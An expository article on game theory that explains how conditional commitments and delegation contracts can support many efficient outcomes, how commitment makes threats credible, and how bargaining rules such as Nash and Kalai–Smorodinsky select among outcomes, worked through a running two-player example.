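# Which efficient outcome conditional commitments select, and how commitment is used for threats

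## What conditional commitments can support, and why they do not pick one outcome

A conditional commitment is a binding, visible instruction that sets a player's action based on the other players' commitments. For example, a shop may advertise a price of $500 and promise to match any competitor's advertised price, or a person may sign a contract that takes effect only if the other party signs it too. Economists have studied these commitments since Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in the 1950s, and computer scientists became interested when software began to act for its users, as bidding agents do in online auctions. Their main finding is that players who can make such commitments can reach nearly any division of the gains from cooperation, even when each is strongly tempted to cheat. This finding does not determine which division they will reach, and some possible divisions leave one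 player worse off than if nobody could commit.

### An example game and the basic terms

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the game below, A can Share, Keep or Harm, and B can Share or Keep. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in dollars.

| | B: Share | B: Keep |
|---|---|---|
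| A: Share | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A: Keep | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A: Harm | 6, −5 | 1, −3 |

The players choose at the same time. Whatever A does, B does better by keeping than by sharing. He gets $7 instead of $5 if she shares, gets $2 instead of $0 if she keeps, and loses $3 instead of $5 if she harms him. Keeping is also A's best action whatever B does, so without commitments both keep and each gets $2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Without the Harm row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose sensibly end up with less than they could have had.

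An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-efficient) if no change can make one player better off without making another worse off. Keep/Keep is not efficient, since both players prefer Share/Share. Suppose A and B can also pay each other. Their payoffs add up to $10 at Share/Share and to less everywhere else, so the efficient outcomes are exactly the ways of splitting $10. These splits form the efficient frontier when plotted on a graph.

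A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. B can hold A to $2 by keeping. A can hold B to −$3 by harming him, because his best reply to Harm is Keep. Harming B costs A a dollar compared with keeping ($1 instead of $2), so she never does it in the game as it stands. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because the player could get at least that much by playing a best response.

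### Conditioning on the other's commitment

A player can try to make cooperation safe by committing conditionally, as in "I will share if you share." But when both players do this, each one's action depends on the other's, and their commitments may fit no pair of actions or more than one. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people deciding whether to go on holiday. If one will do whatever the other does, and the other will do the opposite, no pair of actions fits both commitments. If each will do whatever the other does, two pairs fit, since both can go or both can stay at home.

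Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, avoid the circle by letting each player's commitment depend on the other's chosen commitment, not on the action that results from it. Every pair of commitments then has a definite result. In their example, two divorcing spouses can each be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Lawyers are either tough or flexible, and they know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer is cooperative against another flexible lawyer and aggressive against everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer.

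Suppose the wife has hired a flexible lawyer. Under the table's payoffs for Share and Keep, the husband gets $5 if he hires one too. If he hires a tough lawyer, he gets only $2, because her lawyer turns aggressive in response. If he represents himself, he gets $2 by being aggressive and $0 by being cooperative. So he hires the flexible lawyer, and the same reasoning holds for her. In repeated games, cooperation can survive because players can retaliate later against anyone who cheats. Here a single encounter is enough, because a spouse who switches lawyers also changes how the other side behaves.

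Hiring a lawyer of a known type is a delegation contract, which is a commitment a player makes by hiring an agent, human or machine, whose instructions or pay the other players can see. In an example from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), player 1 offers player 2 either a low share ($5 for player 1, $1 for player 2) or a high one (the reverse), and both get nothing if player 2 refuses. Player 2, acting for himself, would accept the low share, so player 1 offers it. But if player 2 hires an agent who earns a fee only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and player 1 can see that contract, player 1 makes the high offer. If nobody outside can see the contract, most of the effect may vanish. Katz (1991) showed that delegation through unseen contracts leaves the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, although Koçkesen and Ok argue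 that in games where players move in turn, the visible act of hiring someone can still influence the other side.

A computer program can do the flexible lawyer's job. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had each player in a prisoner's dilemma submit a program that can read the other player's program. His program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most the payoff of mutual defection. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) objects that this equilibrium is fragile and unlikely to come about in practice. The program cooperates only with an exact copy of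 itself, so if two well-meaning players submitted versions that differed in one line, both programs would defect.

### How much commitments can support

An outcome is supportable if it is an equilibrium for some set of available commitments. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues is that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least their minmax payoff is supportable, and that a single set of commitment devices supports all of these pairs. Feasible payoffs include averages that the players can reach by drawing lots over outcomes. The commitments are voluntary, so each player may decline to commit and simply choose an action. The other player's device can then respond to the refusal to commit, but not to the action chosen.

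The proof works by construction. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the two descriptions match, the rules add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to draw an outcome from the lottery. If the descriptions differ, both fall-back actions take effect. To support a given payoff pair, both players name the lottery that yields it, pick their numbers at random, and choose as their fall-back the strategy that holds the other player to the minmax payoff. A player gains nothing by changing their own number, because the other player's number is random and so the fraction is random too. A player who names a different lottery triggers the other's fall-back and gets at most the minmax payoff. So neither player gains by deviating if the target pair gives each at least their minmax payoff.

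Some games need the lottery. In a contest described by Kalai and colleagues, two players get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each can secure at least 2 by fighting, and no single pair of actions gives both players more than that, but tossing a coin to decide who gives way gives each an average of 5. Tennenholtz had already proved a similar theorem for programs, but his programs randomise independently, and in a close variant of this contest the best symmetric payoff they can reach is 3⅛ each. For most games, supporting every payoff pair exactly takes infinitely many devices, though a finite set is enough if the players accept probabilities in steps of, say, one hundredth.

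### A unique equilibrium for every efficient outcome

An older result looks stronger. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who act through agents under contracts that everyone knows. It shows that every efficient outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game, the only one that does not rest on responses nobody would carry out. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes how the contracts work. The agent's pay depends on the employer's payoff, but stops rising once that payoff reaches its value in the cooperative outcome. The agent then gains nothing by cheating to raise the employer's payoff further.

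Merzoni points out that the result would not hold if agents had to make an effort that their employers cannot see, because a flat contract pays the same for a wide range of behaviour. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, later got around this problem by letting the contracts depend on one another, much as the flexible lawyers do. According to Kalai and colleagues, the result also covers only outcomes that improve on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and some games have no such equilibrium.

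Uniqueness does not solve the problem of choice, because under the theorem every outcome it covers can be the unique equilibrium of some arrangement. One game cannot have two different unique equilibria, so if an even split and a lopsided split can each be the unique equilibrium, they must be so under different arrangements, with different contracts or different targets. Choosing the arrangement therefore settles the outcome, and the theorem does not specify how to choose it.

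Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, show the same thing in a standard model of two competing firms. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output, and each unit costs *c* to make. The owners hire managers and publish their pay schemes. If pay can depend only on the firm's own revenue and costs, there is one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 2(*a* − *c*)/5*b*. That is more than the (*a* − *c*)/3*b* that each would produce without managers, and well above the (*a* − *c*)/4*b* that would maximise joint profit, so both owners earn less than if neither had delegated. If pay can also depend on the rival's profit, each owner can shape how strongly the manager reacts to the rival's output. Every allocation that gives both owners at least their minimum then becomes an equilibrium, including many that are inefficient for the two firms, so the first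 case had a single equilibrium only because few contracts were permitted. Polo and Tedeschi regard having many equilibria as endemic to models of this kind, because an equilibrium restricts the contracts only near the outcome and leaves the rest of their shape open.

### What A and B can end up with

The same theorem applies to A and B if a commitment can fix a payment as well as an action. Kalai and colleagues note that their result extends easily to games with infinitely many strategies, so it can cover payments. Allowing payments does not change anyone's minmax payoff, because a player who wants to punish can pay nothing.

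Take a contract under which both share and B pays A an amount *t*. (If *t* is negative, A pays B.) A commits to share if B has signed the same contract, and otherwise to harm him. B commits to share and pay *t* if A has signed, and otherwise to keep and pay nothing. If both sign, A gets 5 + *t* and B gets 5 − *t*. If A backs out, B keeps, and she can get at most 2. If B backs out, A harms him, and he can get at most −3. Both therefore stick to the contract as long as 5 + *t* is at least 2 and 5 − *t* is at least −3, which allows any *t* from −3 to 8.

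| B pays A | A ends with | B ends with | B compared with no commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 8 | gains 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | gains 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | no change |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | loses 1 |
| 8 | 13 | −3 | loses 5 |

Every split of the $10 that gives A at least $2 and B at least −$3 is supportable and efficient. In the last two rows, B gets less than the $2 he would have had without commitments. He still signs, or at least gains nothing by refusing, because A has committed to harming him if he doesn't.

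His right to stay out of the commitment stage protects him very little here. He can decline to sign and play Keep, but A's device can play Harm whenever his signature is missing, even though it cannot detect whether he chose Keep or Share. If A were free to reconsider, she would play Keep and save a dollar. Because the commitment prevents her from reconsidering, her threat is believable and extortion is possible.

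If A could not harm B, B could get at least $2 by keeping, whatever A did. His minmax payoff would rise from −3 to 2, and the only supportable splits would be those that give each player between $2 and $8. Nobody carries out Harm in any of the equilibria in the table, but its availability lowers the least that B can end up with by $5. Payments also matter, because without them the worst efficient outcome for B is Keep/Share, which gives him $0 rather than a loss.

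B's position also depends on what happens to A's commitment if B refuses. In the contracts studied by Celik and Peters in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, documents that disagree are void, leaving each player free to choose any action. Under that rule, a refusal would return A and B to Keep/Keep, so B would have no reason to accept less than $2. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not include this protection, and neither does Nash's 1953 theory of threats, in which each player chooses in advance what to do if talks fail.

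Payments can do damage even when nobody can commit to an action. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other. In this version, the total payoff is highest when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, for payoffs of 1 and 2. The first driver can pledge to pay the second $20 only in that case. This makes swerving so expensive for the first driver that going straight becomes the better choice whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. Geffner and colleagues propose letting players pledge only small, capped amounts over many rounds, and continuing only while everyone agrees. They prove that, outside some degenerate cases, this procedure can support every division of the largest total that gives each player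 more than an equilibrium of the original game. For A and B, that means every split in which both get more than $2.

### Too many equilibria

All of these theorems concern what can be an equilibrium. For A and B, the old result of $2 each is still an equilibrium. If each expects the other to stay uncommitted and keep, neither gains by committing, because the other will keep regardless. Bastianello and Ismail observe that with four or more players, if everyone gets the worst possible payoff when commitments clash, every combination of actions can be supported in equilibrium, however bad it is for the players.

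Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "require a high degree of coordination" because there are so many of them. They give the example of an estate agent's office with a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts. Buyer and seller can each sign any contract, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Without talking, they would hardly ever do so. Kalai and colleagues think ordinary, non-binding talk makes it fairly likely that they will, as it does in actual property sales.

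Talking seems likely to help the players find the same document, but less likely to settle the price *t* written in it. Every dollar that A gains from a higher *t* is a dollar that B loses, and talking does not change this. Geffner and colleagues compare the choice among efficient splits to the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement. They suggest fixing in advance a division that applies if the players reach no explicit agreement, such as an equal split of the surplus. This would probably help a good deal in practice, but the division then comes from a convention the players already hold, and a player who expects to do better by holding out has a reason to reject it.

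Differences in expectations can block agreement too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that settling on one efficient outcome may require the players to agree on how the game would have gone without a deal. Their example is again Chicken, in a version where a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets 1, and each gets −9 if they crash. A coin toss over who swerves is worth 3 to each driver. A driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 and rejects the coin toss. If both are confident, no deal seems like an improvement to both. Each driver also has a reason to feign this confidence.

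A and B start out in a better position, because both can work out that they would keep if neither could commit. Once A can bind herself to harm B, they may no longer agree on what happens if they fail to reach an agreement. B can argue that they would get $2 each, and A can argue that the result would be Harm.

Kalai and colleagues raise the possibility of offering players fewer devices, which would support only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In the estate agent's office, this would mean removing most of the contracts from the shelves before the buyer and seller arrive. Someone would need a rule for deciding which contracts stay, such as the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, that picks one outcome from the efficient frontier.

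## Choosing a rule that picks one efficient outcome

A selection rule, which economists also call a bargaining solution, picks one outcome on the basis of two things: the payoffs that the players can reach together, and the disagreement point, meaning what they receive if they fail to agree. For A and B the choice of rule hardly matters. If failing to agree leaves them with $2 each, three of the four best-known rules give each of them $5, and the fourth accepts any split. (A's threat to harm B could move the disagreement point, and the split with it, but assume for now that it stays put.)

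The rules pick different outcomes when the trade-off between the players changes along the frontier. Suppose now that A and B cannot pay each other, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The efficient frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 6) to (6, 4) to (10, 0), with A's payoff first. For every unit B gives up, A gains three units on the first line and only one on the second. The players can draw lots, so every point on the lines is available.

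| Rule | Outcome it selects when disagreement gives 0, 0 | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of the two payoffs | 6 | 4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | same fraction of each player's best possible payoff | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Egalitarian | highest equal payoffs | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Utilitarian | largest sum of the two payoffs | 6 to 10 | 4 to 0 |

### The Nash rule

John Nash proposed his rule in 1950. If the players' payoffs are *x* and *y* and their disagreement payoffs are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the rule maximises (*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂), the product of their gains. In the example the product is 24 at (6, 4) and smaller everywhere else. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the four axioms, or required properties, from which Nash derived it:

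- Pareto optimality: the outcome is efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one player's payoffs does not change which outcome the rule selects.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes become unavailable but the selected one remains, the selection stays the same. (Many writers call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

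The example shows why only the Nash rule has all four properties. Its frontier lies inside a larger problem, whose frontier is the straight line from (0, 8) to (12, 0), and touches that line at (6, 4). Dividing A's payoffs by 12 and B's by 8 makes the larger problem symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select the midpoint of the line, which is (6, 4) in the original units. Moving from the larger problem to the example removes outcomes but keeps (6, 4), so by contraction independence the rule must still select it. The same argument works for any two-player problem, because one can always draw such a line through the Nash outcome.

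Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow a family of weighted Nash rules, which maximise the product of the players' gains after raising each gain to a power that represents that player's bargaining power. A weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B gives (8, 2), and other weights reach the rest of the frontier. The kink at (6, 4) is fairly robust, though, since any weight on A between one third and 0.6 selects it.

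Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a rule to predict what bargainers will do and using it to advise an arbitrator. When one player is averse to risk, the Nash rule looks better as a prediction than as advice. In one of his examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU imports. If the EU's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, the rule sets the tariff at one half. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, so that its payoff is √*t*, the tariff falls to one third. The more risk-averse party may well get worse terms in real negotiations, but an arbitrator would need some further reason to impose them.

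Most critics of the Nash rule reject contraction independence, but Mariotti derives the rule without it in *Fair Bargains*. He combines scale invariance with a fairness principle due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, under which one outcome is better than another if it gives everyone at least as much, and someone more, possibly after the players swap places. Rejecting contraction independence is therefore not enough to reject the Nash rule.

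### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The usual answer is that under the Nash rule a player can end up worse off when the options improve. Suppose the frontier in the example expands to run from (0, 6) to (10, 3) and then straight down to (10, 0). Whatever A receives, B can now have at least as much as before. But the Nash outcome moves from (6, 4) to (10, 3), so B loses one unit.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that avoids this. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most that each player could get without leaving the other below the disagreement point. The rule selects the efficient outcome at which (*x* − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) equals (*y* − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂). In the original example, the best possible payoffs are 10 and 6, and each player gets 62.5% of their best possible payoff. When the frontier expands, the outcome moves from (6.25, 3.75) to about (6.67, 4), so both players gain.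 The rule keeps Nash's first three axioms and replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a player not lose when the set of outcomes grows and the other player's best possible payoff stays the same.

A drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that outcomes nobody would agree to can affect the result. Suppose a new law forbids any outcome that gives A more than 8. The old Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is still legal, but the rule now selects about (5.54, 4.15) because A's best possible payoff has fallen from 10 to 8. The Nash outcome stays at (6, 4). A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can argue that the change makes sense because A has less to hold out for, while a defender of Nash can argue that it doesn't because A was never going to get 10.

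Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, rejects the idea that a player whose best possible outcome is better deserves more. He studies cooperation among agents too far apart in the universe to communicate, and looks for a rule that all of them might arrive at separately. In one case, three players divide a surplus of one unit, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half the surplus to the shared aim and half to the third player. The Nash rule gives two thirds to the shared aim, because the gain from it appears twice in the product the rule maximizes. Treutlein considers the equal split wrong. The case can also count against the Nash rule, since a player who manages to take part as two players gets more.

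This dispute matters much more in some problems than in others. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and looks for the problem in which two rules are furthest apart. For the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, that problem has a frontier from (0, 1) to (½, 1) to (1, 0). The Nash rule gives (½, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (⅔, ⅔), so moving from the first to the second lowers the second player's payoff by a third. In the example with A and B, the gap is only a quarter of a unit. A less familiar rule picks the point from which a straight line to the disagreement point cuts the feasible set into two equal areas. Steinerberger finds that, by this measure, the equal-area rule lies almost exactly between the other two. For A and B it gives (6.2, 3.8).

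### The egalitarian and utilitarian rules

The egalitarian rule raises both players' gains equally until they reach the frontier, so that *x* − *d*₁ = *y* − *d*₂. It satisfies symmetry and a stronger monotonicity axiom than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, under which no player loses when the options expand, even if the players' best possible payoffs change. It violates scale invariance and is sometimes not fully efficient. If B could never get more than 4 in the example, the rule would select (4, 4), although (6, 4) would give A two more units without reducing B's payoff. The lexicographic maxmin rule avoids this inefficiency by raising the lowest payoff as far as possible and then the next lowest.

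The utilitarian rule maximises *x* + *y*. Every point from (6, 4) to (10, 0) has the same total of 10, so the rule does not pick a single outcome here, and it allows one at which B gains nothing by agreeing. In a game that Treutlein constructs, the players get 0 each without a compromise, and maximising the sum of their payoffs gives them −1 and 3, so the first player would refuse. Dividing each player's payoffs by their variance first, as some philosophers recommend, selects the same outcome.

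One argument for the utilitarian rule, from *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023), requires a rule to always select what a single decision-maker with consistent preferences over lotteries would like best. Such a decision-maker cannot be strictly better or worse off from randomising between equally good options. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule meets this requirement. Together with some standard axioms, the requirement leads to the relative utilitarian rule, which rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and picks the outcome with the highest sum. For A and B, that outcome is (6, 4).

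Peitler's condition on randomising is the most questionable. Many people would rather toss a coin for an indivisible object than simply give it to either claimant, and a rule that meets the condition cannot reflect that preference. Rescaling also fails to prevent very unequal results. Steinerberger considers a frontier from (0, 1) to (1, *ε*), where *ε* is tiny. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are both close to an equal split, but the utilitarian rule gives the first player 1 and the second only *ε*, because this makes the total larger by about *ε*/2.

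### Which rules need comparable payoffs

In bargaining theory a payoff usually represents one person's preferences over lotteries. Such preferences do not fix a unit, so doubling all of B's payoffs leaves his preferences unchanged. The frontier then runs from (0, 12) to (6, 8) to (10, 0). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select the same actual outcomes as before, with B's numbers doubled. The egalitarian rule gives both players about 6.67, which in the old units means 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B, over one unit less for B than before the doubling. In the old units, the utilitarian rule now selects (6, 4), but it selects (10, 0) if A's payoffs are doubled instead of B's.

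So the egalitarian and plain utilitarian rules make sense only if a unit of payoff means the same for both players. Two firms bargaining over profit can use either rule without much difficulty, because money gives them a common unit. But equal sums of money don't benefit a rich person and a poor person equally, so someone has to decide whether to equalise money or benefit. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian rules avoid this comparison, but they still require each player's preferences over lotteries, which players can misreport.

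More axioms seem unlikely to settle the argument. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) starts from five axioms that it describes as uncontroversial and derives another rule, which gives each of two players half of their best possible payoff and splits what remains equally. For A and B, that is (5, 3) plus one unit each, or (6, 4) again. Several rules select this kink in the frontier, but they would generally select different points on a smoothly curved one.

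### Talk and salience

A selection rule helps two players with conditional commitments only if both use the same one. Treutlein proves a version of this for players whose actions contribute separately to everyone's payoffs. If each player maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, but different players use different weights, the outcome is generally inefficient, even though every player is trying to compromise.

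Talking before signing lets the players name a rule, but they know what each rule would give them, so they disagree about the rule as they did about the payoffs. A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash and Nash to the egalitarian rule, and B's order is the reverse. Talk probably helps more if they settle the rule before they know which problems they will face, because then neither can tell which rule will give them more. Two companies that expect to trade for years are in roughly this position, unlike two people bargaining over a single known frontier.

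Thomas Schelling argued that people can often solve such problems through salience, by coordinating on an outcome because it stands out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. Treutlein thinks the Nash rule could stand out in the same way for agents who cannot communicate, since it is simple and many axioms and bargaining models support it. He also reports that searches for academic papers return more than ten times as many on the Nash rule as on its rival, though he says Nash's fame and the rule's earlier date may explain some of this.

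Outside universities, other outcomes stand out. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, found that bargainers favoured offers that split the difference between the last two on the table in all seven settings they studied, including used-car sales, injury claims, rickshaw rides and trade tariffs. This is good evidence that a shared convention can guide real negotiations. But the midpoint depends on the offers, so a player who expects the other to split the difference has a reason to start with an extreme demand.

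There is also some reason to expect conventions to vary. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norm a society could sustain most easily when people can break it at a cost. Depending on the technology assumed, that norm can be the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money. Salience therefore solves the problem for players who share a convention and know that they do, but two players from different places, or two programs from different developers, may each find a different outcome obvious.

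### Coin-toss contracts

Players can sometimes avoid choosing between two outcomes by drawing lots. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who both want something they cannot divide, such as custody of a child. Each can insist or yield.

| | Player 2: Insist | Player 2: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Insist | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Player 1: Yield | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The two players can sign a contract under which a mediator flips a coin to decide who insists, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. Without a mediator, each player can instead submit a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, player 1 insists and player 2 yields. If they differ, the roles are reversed. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average whatever the other submits, so neither has to trust the other. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each player openly submits a large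 number, the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the player who built the number can prove it later by revealing the factors.

The selection rules also treat the toss differently. The Nash product is 6 at each of the two outcomes and 6.25 at the toss, so the Nash rule strictly favours randomising, which Peitler's condition forbids. The sum is 5 in all three cases, so a rule that maximises the sum is indifferent between them.

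Tossing a coin nearly solves the problem in this game, because the two outcomes mirror each other and even odds are the obvious choice. The first frontier isn't symmetric. Tossing a fair coin between A's best outcome and B's gives expected payoffs of (5, 3), and both players prefer (6, 4). Tossing between (6, 4) and (10, 0) is efficient at any odds, but the odds determine how much each player gets, so A and B will disagree about them.

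### Menus with fewer contracts

Kalai and colleagues credit the idea of a menu limited to efficient or fair outcomes to Nash (1953), Raiffa (1953) and Kalai and Rosenthal (1978). In the simplest version, the estate agent offers only one contract, which gives A 6 and B 4. Each player can sign it or refuse. Neither can hold out for a better contract, and signing is never worse than refusing.

This works well if the agent knows the payoffs. If not, the agent has to offer a procedure whose equilibrium depends on what the players know about each other, and such a procedure can't always narrow the result to one outcome. In *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, Vartiainen (2006) studies the division of a cake when the designer wants every Nash equilibrium of the procedure to be acceptable. He argues that the narrowest target that is efficient, symmetric and achievable is the set of all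 efficient outcomes that give both players at least their midpoint payoffs. For A and B, whose midpoint is (5, 3), this set would run from (5, 4⅓) through (6, 4) to (7, 3). It includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes but not the egalitarian one.

Procedures in which players take turns can do better, assuming nobody makes threats they would not carry out. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes one that leads to the Nash outcome when players cannot revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome when they can revise them freely. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) presents another that implements the lexicographic maxmin rule for any number of players. A designer can thus obtain a single outcome without knowing the payoffs, but still has to choose the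 rule.

Whether a restricted menu solves the problem depends on who writes it. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body supplies the commitment devices or the players invent their own. A court or a trading platform can impose a menu on people who would not have agreed on one. If A and B write the menu themselves, A will want it to contain (6.25, 3.75) and B will want it to contain (4.5, 4.5).

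### Bargaining over the rule

Players who favour different rules could also submit them to a procedure that settles the conflict. Van Damme (1986) proposed the first such model in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each player names a rule and claims what it would give them. If the claims cannot both be met, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a player more than that player claimed, applies both rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeats the process.

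Suppose A names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule. A claims 6.25 and B claims 4, which together is 0.25 more than is available. The procedure removes all outcomes above 6.25 for A or above 4 for B. The Nash rule still gives B 4. But the players' best possible payoffs are now 6.25 and 4 instead of 10 and 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A only about 6.10. In the next round it gives her about 6.04, and her claims approach 6, which is what she would have received by naming the Nash rule at the start.

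Van Damme proved that only the Nash rule is an equilibrium choice in every two-player bargaining problem when players must name rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that a player benefits when the opponent becomes more averse to risk. Players cannot name the egalitarian or plain utilitarian rule, because neither is scale invariant. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, later used a different procedure that lets any number of players name any rule and still supports the Nash rule.

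The example suggests why the Nash rule does so well under van Damme's procedure. Each round removes outcomes, and the Nash rule satisfies contraction independence, which means its choice stays the same when other outcomes are removed. Someone who rejects that axiom has little reason to accept a procedure that favors rules satisfying it.

Later work supports this suspicion. Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure so that it leads only to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, changed Chun's version and obtained the egalitarian rule. In *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (1999), she showed that van Damme's procedure can end in an inefficient outcome, and fixed this without changing his conclusion. She did much the same for Chun's procedure in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002). Anbarci and Yi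 (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, instead raised the disagreement point in steps until it reaches the frontier, so that the players secure part of the gains before settling the rest.

Any of these procedures would serve A and B well if they had already agreed to use it. But choosing among van Damme's, Chun's and Naeve-Steinweg's procedures amounts to choosing among the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. A and B can work out what each would bring them, so in bargaining over the procedure they would indirectly be bargaining over the rule.

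More modestly, each player can commit in advance to accept any rule from a published set, provided the other does the same. If A and B both list the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, only a quarter of a unit remains in dispute, and they can settle it with a coin toss. The average outcome is still efficient because both outcomes lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier. If they listed the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules instead, the average would be (5.375, 4.125), which is slightly inside the frontier, so both players could still gain.

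Each player also has a reason to list only the rules that favour them. If A lists only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B only the egalitarian one, their commitments do not match, and the outcome depends on what they have arranged for clashing demands. Longer lists make a match more likely, but if one player is known to accept every rule, the other has a reason to list only one. As with talk, this should be less of a problem if the players publish their lists before they know their frontier, since A cannot yet tell that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule will be worth an extra quarter of a unit to her.

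## Deciding what counts as the outcome without agreement

Most selection rules divide the gains over a disagreement point, so A and B have to settle what each would get without a deal. When players can pay each other, the disagreement point matters more than the choice of rule. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the major bargaining and arbitration rules then all give the same split, because each rule gives both players the same gain over the disagreement point. But three plausible disagreement points give A and B three different splits of their $10.

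| Disagreement point | A and B without a deal | Split of the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without commitments | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Threats that the players choose | 1, −3 | 7, 3 |
| Minmax payoffs | 2, −3 | 7.5, 2.5 |

If *s* is the largest total the players can reach, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are A's and B's disagreement payoffs, then A gets *d*₁ + ½(*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂), which simplifies to ½*s* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂), and B gets ½*s* − ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂). So only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the split. A gains 50 cents for every dollar she adds to her own disagreement payoff or takes off B's.

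### The equilibrium and the minmax payoffs

The equilibrium without commitments seems the most natural choice. Both players can expect to end up at Keep/Keep if talks fail, without anyone forcing them to.

One problem with using an equilibrium as the disagreement point is that many games have several. In Chicken, either driver may be the one who swerves, and each would choose the equilibrium in which the other does. Treutlein finds another problem in games with more than two players, where two players may be able to make a deal that leaves a third worse off than in the equilibrium. In some of these games, every compromise that gives all players at least their equilibrium payoffs is unstable, because some group would do better by leaving it. He takes this as a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the disagreement point.

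The minmax payoffs avoid the problem of multiple equilibria, because each player has exactly one. But A and B can't receive theirs at the same time, because the two payoffs are calculated using different actions by A. A's is $2, which she secures by keeping. B's is −$3, which he gets only if she harms him, and harming him leaves her with $1.

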